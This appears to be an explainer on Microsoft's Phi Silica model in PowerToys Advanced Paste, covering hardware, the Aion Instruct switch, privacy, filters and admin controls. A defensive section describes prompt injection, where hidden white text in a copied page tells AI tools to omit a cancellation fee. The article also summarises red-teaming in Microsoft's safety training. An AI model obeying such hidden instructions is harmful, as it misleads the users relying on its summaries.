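A PC with a suitable graphics card but no NPU probably can't run Phi Silica in the stable release of PowerToys. In its August announcement, Microsoft promises the model on "supported Windows devices", which could include such a PC, but the more specific sources all mention an NPU. The settings text in khmyznikov's April draft listed one as a requirement. Pureinfotech wrote in August that the feature is for compatible Copilot+ PCs with an NPU, and Windows Central reported that the model runs on the NPU.

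To run on GPUs, Advanced Paste would also need a version of the Windows App SDK that supports them, because the draft includes its own copy of the SDK. In June, only experimental versions had that support, and Microsoft doesn't support those in finished products. TechSpot noted at the time that GPU support was for developers to build with and wasn't yet a feature for everyday users.

Microsoft could add GPU support to PowerToys without redesigning the feature, because the draft code checks whether Windows reports the model as ready instead of inspecting the hardware. Once Advanced Paste uses a suitable SDK, Windows could report that the model is ready on a GPU, and the same code should accept it. Owners of RTX cards can check the status on the Advanced Paste settings page after each major update. Until the status changes, they can run a model on the card through Ollama or Foundry Local.

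### Aion Instruct will replace Phi Silica

At its Build conference on 2 June 2026, Microsoft announced two local models, Aion 1.0 Instruct and Aion 1.0 Plan. Instruct does the same kind of work as Phi Silica, such as summarising and rewriting. Plan is a larger model for tasks with several steps.

Microsoft has since confirmed that Instruct will replace Phi Silica in Windows. On 13 November, Al-Joundi (2026) wrote in *Microsoft Aion Instruct* that Copilot+ PCs in the Windows Insider programme would start receiving the model in late November, and everyone else in late January. The Insider date then moved to 4 December, according to 自由時報's *微軟Windows本機AI將換新模型 參數減少近4成、輸入容量增至9倍* (2026), a Taiwanese news article that still gives late January 2027 for the general release.

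| | Phi Silica | Aion 1.0 Instruct | Aion 1.0 Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Parameters** | 3.8 billion | 2.3 billion | 14 billion |
| **Context limit** | About 3,500 tokens | About 32,000 tokens | About 32,000 tokens |
| **Main purpose** | Writing and summarising | Writing and summarising | Reasoning and using tools |
| **Status in December 2026** | In use on Copilot+ PCs | In the Edge browser; planned for Insider PCs from 4 December | Announced; release date unclear |

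By these figures, Aion Instruct is about 40% smaller than Phi Silica, or 30% smaller if Tadimeti and colleagues' count of 3.3 billion is correct.

A smaller model should be faster, because the PC has less to read from memory for each token. If Microsoft stores both models at 4 bits per weight, the weights shrink from 1.9 GB to about 1.15 GB. At the same memory speed, a PC that generates 20 tokens per second would generate about 33, and rewriting a short email would take six seconds instead of ten. Al-Joundi promises "more responsive" experiences but gives no measurements.

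The longer context is harder to fit in a laptop's memory. With Phi-3-mini's dimensions, a 32,000-token KV cache would take about 12.6 GB, most of the memory in a 16 GB PC. Aion Instruct must store its keys and values much more compactly, unless Windows limits it to shorter texts on PCs with less memory.

Microsoft has also made Aion Instruct available outside Windows. It planned to publish the weights in July but did so on 19 November, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The MIT licence lets almost anyone use and modify them. *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on the same day the model replaced Phi-4-mini as the built-in language model of Microsoft's Edge browser. Microsoft considers the two comparable in quality on everyday web tasks. That is encouraging, but it is Microsoft's own judgement, and the comparison is with Phi-4-mini rather than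 Phi Silica.

Microsoft warns that the model is poor at general knowledge questions and complex reasoning, and that it can invent facts, according to 自由時報. Weak knowledge and reasoning matter little when the user wants a paragraph tidied up, but invented facts are a problem in any rewrite.

### What the switch would mean for PowerToys

Most apps won't need new code, because they request the language model that Windows provides, and Windows will provide Aion Instruct instead of Phi Silica. Advanced Paste works the same way, so unless Microsoft makes an exception, its Phi Silica actions will use Aion Instruct after the switch. The settings page may still show the old name until Microsoft updates it.

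Long texts should benefit most. Aion Instruct could summarise a 6,000-token article in one go instead of in pieces. If it reads the prompt at Phi Silica's 2024 speed, this would take roughly 15 seconds rather than 40. Long rewrites would also become possible. The original and the new version could each be almost 16,000 tokens long, but generating the new version at 33 tokens per second would take about eight minutes.

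Some saved prompts may give worse results after the switch. Al-Joundi warns that the new model behaves differently, and that developers of apps with highly customised prompts will have to take action. In Advanced Paste, users often write their own prompts. Microsoft can adjust the built-in prompt for Fix Spelling and Grammar, but it can't test everyone's custom actions. People who rely on a custom action should try it with the new model on a few familiar texts before using it on anything important.

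Developers who trained LoRA add-ons for Phi Silica will have to retrain them for Aion Instruct. This shouldn't affect Advanced Paste, since khmyznikov's draft doesn't mention a LoRA add-on.

Aion Instruct will also add an invisible watermark to its text because some regions have rules on identifying AI-generated content. Al-Joundi advises developers to check any code that processes the model's output, which suggests that the watermark can alter the text. If so, text pasted into program code or a data file might cause problems, though an ordinary email would look the same.

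Microsoft also plans to support Nvidia's RTX series and AMD's RDNA 4 graphics cards, adding each configuration once it meets Microsoft's standards. PowerToys users with these cards could benefit, but only if Advanced Paste supports GPUs by then.

In June, Microsoft (2026) released a preview of Aion Instruct in Edge that could also run on a PC's main processor, without a GPU. Microsoft's plans for Windows cover NPUs and GPUs, so a PC with neither might run the model in the browser but not through Advanced Paste. If someone converts the model's open weights to a format that Ollama or Foundry Local accepts, Advanced Paste could use the same model on an ordinary PC, or on one in China, though this would take more setup.

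### Aion Plan and chained actions

Aion Plan could eventually matter more to PowerToys than its sibling model because it can call tools. This means it can select and use another program's functions, then continue with the result. Advanced Paste needs this ability for chained actions, which it still offers only with OpenAI's models. A local model that calls tools could do the whole chain on the PC.

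Microsoft hasn't announced any such plan for PowerToys. In June it promised Plan, the 14-billion-parameter Aion model, for capable devices "in the coming months". *Unmetered Intelligence* (2026), a September report from the analyst firm Signal65, lists both Aion models together as "Shipping / coming", so it doesn't show whether Plan had been released. Plan's size will also limit which PCs can run it. At 4 bits each, its parameters take about 7 GB before the KV cache, nearly half the memory of a 16 GB laptop.

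### Hybrid Intelligence

Phi Silica's arrival in PowerToys is a small part of Microsoft's effort to run AI on Windows PCs. The company presented its latest plans on 7 October 2026 under the name "hybrid intelligence", meaning that some AI tasks run on the PC and others in the cloud. *Microsoft shows off new Windows software, revamped for agentic AI* (Herrera, 2026) describes an example from the event in which Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, would gather the files a person needs for a tax return on their laptop without using the cloud.

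HydraFusion, a system from Microsoft's GitHub division, decides where each task runs by routing tasks to different models. Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* that an experimental preview was due in October. Microsoft expected the new Copilot features to follow over the coming months.

In Advanced Paste, the user picks the provider. Automatic routing is more convenient, particularly for people who don't know which model is good at what. But for text that mustn't leave the PC, a fixed choice is easier to understand.

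Microsoft's motives are partly commercial. The Information's *Microsoft Debuts Nvidia-Powered PCs with On-Device AI, Following Apple’s Breakout Hit* presents the October announcement as a response to Apple's Mac Mini, a small desktop that has become popular for running AI models locally. Microsoft told customers that local AI would lower their costs. It also gains if people replace old machines, because it sells PCs and earns money from Windows.

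### Are NPUs useful yet?

Microsoft's main argument for local AI is that it is "unmetered", meaning that PC owners can use the model as much as they like without paying for each token. Signal65's framework for judging operating systems likewise lists local AI that runs continuously at no cost per token as a source of value. On this view, Phi Silica in PowerToys uses a chip that the user has already paid for and that might otherwise sit idle.

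Others are less impressed by what the chips have done so far. Bowden (2026), in *Windows 11's Hybrid Intelligence features will breathe new life into Copilot+ PCs*, calls the time before the October announcement "a period of stagnation". Anderson (2026) implies much the same in his headline, *Microsoft's AI Laptop Chip Is Finally Getting Something To Do*. Both see the new features as an improvement, so they are criticising Microsoft's first two years of Copilot+ PCs more than the idea of local AI.

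Huculak thinks that a mix of local and cloud AI makes sense, but that a powerful NPU doesn't make Windows better until developers write software that uses it. Microsoft claims that the Snapdragon X2 Plus runs local AI up to 95% faster than its predecessor, but he points out that this is one benchmark result, not a measure of Windows as a whole.

Davuluri said at the October event that Windows PCs run more than 2 trillion inferences a month locally. An inference is one run of a model, and some features need many. Blurring the background of a video call 30 times a second takes 108,000 inferences an hour, so 18.5 million hours of calls would account for the total. Spread over 50 million PCs, that is about 22 minutes each per month. The figure shows that NPUs are in use, but it doesn't show that many people use them for writing.

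The hardware requirement is the harder part to defend, because the GPU tests show that Phi Silica can run without an NPU, as models in Ollama and Foundry Local already could. Microsoft still requires an NPU for Copilot+ PCs and is giving those PCs Aion Instruct first. Tom's Hardware therefore went too far in seeing the tests as a sign that Microsoft was planning to reverse course after two years of steering people towards laptops with NPUs.

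The NPU's main advantage is efficiency. It can run a model without draining the battery or slowing down a game, which is valuable for a feature people use many times a day on a laptop. Avoiding online fees matters less for Advanced Paste, because a few short corrections a day cost very little. It would matter more to someone who processes thousands of texts with the command-line tool from PowerToys 0.102. Phi Silica is a free and convenient extra for people who already own a Copilot+ PC, but others would find it hard to justify buying a new laptop for this feature alone.

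## What does local processing protect, and what can still go wrong?

Phi Silica processes copied text on the PC, so no AI company receives a copy. This removes the main privacy risk of pasting with AI. The text can still leave the PC in other ways, and a local model can make the same kinds of mistakes as an online one.

### Where the copied text goes

In one working day, a clipboard might hold a password, a client's address, part of an unsigned contract and a private message. Each item usually stays there until the user copies something else. If someone copies a password, then tries to copy an email for correction but misses the C key, the next AI paste processes the password instead.

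If the action uses an online provider, Advanced Paste sends the password to that company. In 2024, when OpenAI was the only provider, the Windows news site Winaero wrote that the app would send "everything" to OpenAI's servers, which in practice means the instruction and the copied text. The provider's terms, which Microsoft advises users to read, determine how long it keeps this data and whether it trains models on it. Even under strict terms, a lawyer who has promised not to share a client's documents breaks that promise by sending them.

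If the action uses Phi Silica, the text goes only to Windows. Microsoft states in its transparency note that neither it nor any third party receives prompts or outputs while the model is running. Foundry Local and Ollama offer the same basic protection, and Microsoft promoted them in 2025 as a way to keep user data on the device. There is no obvious reason to think Phi Silica is more private than either.

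Users can partly test Microsoft's statement by disconnecting the PC from the internet and running an action. If the action works, the model doesn't need a connection, but a program could still save the text and send it later. Outsiders can check PowerToys for this by reading its public source code, but they can't do the same for the Windows components that run the model.

Microsoft lists privacy-sensitive work among Phi Silica's intended uses. In the same note, it warns developers against building features that give the model health records or financial details without suitable safeguards. These are compatible because privacy isn't the only risk. The model could also get a dose wrong when rewriting a medical note, which would be dangerous even if the note never left the laptop.

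### What Microsoft's statement doesn't cover

The statement covers only the time when the model is running. Other parts of Windows and PowerToys handle the copied text before and after that.

Clipboard history can still expose text that Phi Silica processes locally. Advanced Paste has a setting that turns the history on, and Windows then keeps earlier copied items as well as the latest one. Anyone at the unlocked PC can look through them. Windows can also sync copied text between a person's devices through their Microsoft account if they turn that on, so a note that Phi Silica corrected locally could still pass through Microsoft's servers.

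PowerToys also sends Microsoft telemetry, which is data about how people use the program. In 2024 Microsoft improved the telemetry in version 0.82 to learn more about token usage and the popularity of clipboard history, according to the release notes on NTCompatible, a Windows news site. heise's *Powertoys 0.82* also reports the change. A token count shows roughly how long a text was, but not its content. Microsoft may collect different data now. It advises developers who use Phi Silica not to log prompts or responses without informed consent, and if the PowerToys team follows this advice, the telemetry shouldn't include the text itself.

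Diagnostic reports are more likely to expose something by accident. PowerToys can create a report file to help developers investigate a bug. Pureinfotech reports that since August 2026, the settings page has shown details of the saved file and offered a shortcut for creating a GitHub issue. PowerToys issues are public, so anyone can read what a user posts there.

The masking that Microsoft added on 1 December 2026 reduces this risk. WinFuture, which credits this detail to the news site Windows Report, doesn't say which settings Microsoft considers sensitive. A saved prompt might name a client or an unannounced product, so it is still worth reading a report before posting it. Reports from older versions and settings files that users attach by hand remain unmasked.

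Local processing also can't protect text after the user pastes it. Someone who corrects a message with Phi Silica and pastes it into webmail has given it to the webmail company. Before then, other desktop programs can usually read the clipboard, so local processing doesn't protect the text from malware either.

### Sending text to the wrong provider

Suppose Maria works in human resources and has two custom actions. Ctrl+Alt+1 runs "Fix spelling", which uses Phi Silica on her PC. Ctrl+Alt+2 runs "Make formal", which uses an online model because she prefers its style. She copies a note about a colleague's sick leave, meaning to fix the spelling, but presses Ctrl+Alt+2 by mistake and sends the note to the online model.

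Advanced Paste sends the note to the online provider. A few seconds later, the preview shows a formal version, and Maria realises her mistake and rejects the rewrite. This stops the paste, but the provider already has the note. Cancelling the request while it was running would probably have been too late as well, because Advanced Paste sends the text at the start.

Maria could cause the same leak even with the right shortcut. If "Fix spelling" used the default provider instead of its own, and Maria changed the default to an online model for one translation, her later corrections would go online too. She might not notice for weeks, because the corrections would look much the same. If she used a script to run the wrong action on a folder of 200 personnel notes through the command-line tool, the provider would receive all 200.

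A PC with confidential documents is safest with no online providers in Advanced Paste. People who need both local and online providers should assign Phi Silica to each confidential action instead of relying on the default. It also helps to put the destination in the action's name, as in "Make formal (online)", and to choose shortcuts that are hard to confuse.

Microsoft suggests that developers consider an online fallback for when the local model is too slow, provided the user consents. It hasn't announced one for Advanced Paste. If it adds one, users who chose Phi Silica for privacy would need to know before their text leaves the PC.

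### Safety training

Phi Silica has two main safeguards against harmful content. Microsoft trained the underlying model to avoid producing it, and Windows adds separate filters.

For the training, Microsoft used a five-stage "break-fix" method similar to the one in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, a technical report on its Phi-3 models. The name comes from repeatedly looking for ways to make the model misbehave and then training it to behave better. The report describes a cycle:

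1. The developers collect examples of risky requests and suitable responses.
2. They train the model on these examples.
3. They measure its behaviour with standard safety tests.
4. A red team, a group that plays the part of an attacker, tries to provoke harmful answers.
5. The developers identify the weaknesses that remain and collect new examples for the next round.

The cycle is useful because a fixed set of tests covers only the problems its designers thought of. A red team can find others, such as a request that the model refuses at first but accepts several messages later. But the cycle can fix only the weaknesses that someone finds, so it can't guarantee safe answers.

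Microsoft did this training before it reduced the weights to 4 bits. Compression lowered the model's test scores and may also have affected its safety. Microsoft reports that the model, the system design and the programming interface went through a responsible AI assessment and reviews by a safety board. But its post doesn't include safety scores from before and after compression, so readers can't tell whether the model's safety changed.

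### Content filters

The filters check both the prompt and the answer for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. In Advanced Paste, the prompt includes the copied text, so a request with a harmless instruction can fail because of what the user copied.

Microsoft says this moderation runs locally, so the check doesn't require sending the text to an online service. Its categories match those of Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's online moderation service.

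Each category has several severity levels. Developers can set a different limit for each category, and different limits for prompts and answers. An app for children might block even mild violence, while a tool for crime writers might allow more. By default, Windows blocks content at the highest severity level, and Microsoft states that the system won't return such content even if a developer relaxes the filters.

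Microsoft doesn't appear to have published the settings that PowerToys uses. If Advanced Paste keeps the defaults, ordinary messages should rarely cause a problem. Microsoft also hasn't described a way for PowerToys users to change the limits.

The filters can still block harmless text, which is known as over-blocking. If a journalist copies a report about a shooting and asks for a two-sentence summary, the filter may classify the report as violent because it describes deaths and injuries, although summarising it would hurt nobody. A restrained news report will probably pass at the default level, but graphic testimony from the trial might not. Nurses who write about self-harm and lawyers who handle assault cases could have the same problem.

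Over-blocking can also reduce privacy. If Phi Silica blocks a witness statement, the quickest solution is to try an online provider, but such sensitive text should stay on the PC. A local model in Ollama or Foundry Local would be a better second choice. Microsoft advises shortening or reformatting text after an unexpected block, so the user could also remove the graphic passage and process the rest.

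### Errors and bias

None of the four filter categories covers factual errors. If Phi Silica changes "The tenant may not sublet the flat" to "The tenant may sublet the flat", the new sentence contains no hate, sex, violence or self-harm, so the filters would not block it. Changes of meaning like those in Microsoft's rewriting study would pass for the same reason.

The model can also add details that aren't in the original text. If a user asks it to make a reply to a customer more complete, it may add a delivery date. Language models produce likely text, and a reply about a late order is likely to contain a date. An instruction such as "Do not add any facts" may reduce the problem but can't rule it out.

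Microsoft warns about overreliance, when people accept wrong answers because the mistakes are hard to spot, and gives the example of a doctor doing so. It also calls for human review when a text informs medical, legal or financial decisions. Such review is harder with a clipboard tool because people use it to save a few seconds, often on texts that don't seem important at the time. A casual message to a colleague can later become the only record of what they agreed.

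Biased output is harder to notice because each sentence can look reasonable. Microsoft lists stereotypes about gender, race, ethnicity and religion among the model's possible faults. These could appear, for example, in translations from Japanese, which often leaves out the subject of a sentence. Translating a note that an engineer will call back and then go home may require a pronoun in English, and the model may write "he" without any evidence. A manager who uses the same tool to polish 30 performance reviews could introduce a pattern that no single review reveals, such as describing confident men and women in different terms.

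Microsoft recommends that developers test for such differences, but its public documents on Phi Silica include no results for bias, so it is unclear how often the problem occurs.

### Instructions hidden in copied text

A language model receives the user's instruction and the copied text together, and it can't reliably distinguish one from the other. Someone can exploit this by placing instructions in a web page or document that other people are likely to copy from. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

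The instructions can be invisible to the reader, for example if they are written in white text on a white background. Suppose a seller hides a sentence telling AI tools to leave out the cancellation fee. If a customer copies the page and asks Phi Silica for a summary, the model may follow the hidden sentence and omit the fee.

Microsoft acknowledges this weakness and says content filters reduce the risk without eliminating it. The filters probably do little in this example, because a request to omit a fee fits none of the four categories. Safety training may not help much either, since leaving details out is a normal part of summarising.

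A hidden instruction can distort what the user pastes, but the possible damage is limited because Phi Silica only returns text to Advanced Paste. As far as Microsoft has documented, it can't open files, visit websites or send messages there, so it can't email the clipboard to a stranger. The chained actions available with OpenAI's models carry more risk, because the model can also create files and choose which steps to run. A local model would also become riskier if Microsoft gave it tools in Advanced Paste.

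The risk also depends on where the output goes. A misleading summary in a private notebook does little harm, but text pasted into a command line can run as a command, so people should always read AI output before pasting it there.

As a simple precaution, users can paste suspicious web text into Notepad before using AI on it. Notepad ignores the page's colours and font sizes, so white or tiny letters become readable. This won't expose every trick, and a visible instruction can also work if the user doesn't read the text.

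### How much does the preview help?

The preview works well for catching obvious failures, such as an answer in the wrong language or a reply to a message the user only wanted to correct. The user rejects the result and loses a few seconds.

A changed name or a missing condition is harder to catch, because finding it requires comparing the result with the original. Reading both versions of a 150-word email takes about 75 seconds at 240 words a minute, while Phi Silica writes the new version in about ten seconds. Many people will skim the result instead, especially after seeing many good ones.

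A sensible compromise is to check the details that would do the most harm if wrong, which in most messages are names, numbers, dates and words such as "not" or "unless". It also helps to keep the original after sending the message, so the user can go back to it if the recipient asks a strange question.

The preview is a setting, so some users will have it turned off. A script that runs Advanced Paste from the command line may not give anyone a chance to review each result either. For a large batch, someone should at least check a sample before using the rest.

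### The AI notice

The compliance notice that Microsoft added to Paste with AI in December 2026 is consistent with its existing advice to developers, which is to disclose when AI has generated content and not to present it as written by a person.

WinFuture describes a notice shown to the person using the tool, not a label in the pasted text. Recipients therefore won't see it, and the sender still has to decide whether to add a label. That decision may be different for a corrected comma than for a letter that the model wrote almost entirely. The notice also doesn't make the text more accurate.

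### Controls for users and administrators

| Control | Who can use it | What it does | What it doesn't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Paste with AI switch** | User | Turns the AI feature on or off | Affect the ordinary conversions |
| **Provider list** | User | Lets the user remove every online provider | Stop someone from adding one again |
| **Preview** | User | Shows an AI result before pasting | Recall text from an online provider |
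| **Clipboard history** | User or administrator | Controls whether Windows saves earlier items | Remove the latest item from the clipboard |
| **Policy on online models** | Administrator | Disables online models in Advanced Paste and blocks API key entry | Stop staff from using an AI website |
| **Policy on preview versions** | Administrator | Controls early PowerToys updates on managed PCs | Choose a provider for each action |

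Administrators apply these policies through Group Policy, a Windows system for managing settings on many PCs. According to Neowin, Microsoft added the rule against online models in PowerToys 0.81.1, the first update after Advanced Paste appeared in 2024. heise's *Powertoys 0.81.1* also reports the new policy and notes that users have to opt in to AI. The update also fixed the settings page, which had shown an option to turn clipboard history on or off even where an organisation's policy didn't allow it.

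When Microsoft introduced the rule, blocking online models meant blocking the AI feature, because OpenAI was the only provider. Now an organisation might be able to block online providers and still let staff correct text with Phi Silica. For a hospital or law firm, this could be one of the most useful results of the August change. But the rule is older than every local provider in Advanced Paste, so before relying on it, administrators should check on one PC that an online action fails and a Phi Silica action still works.

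The policy on preview versions came with PowerToys 0.101, the same release as Phi Silica. Organisations can use the policy to control preview updates on managed devices (Microsoft, 2026). An administrator could keep previews off most PCs and allow them on a few test machines. For Phi Silica, this would have given the organisation about two weeks to try the new provider before the stable release.
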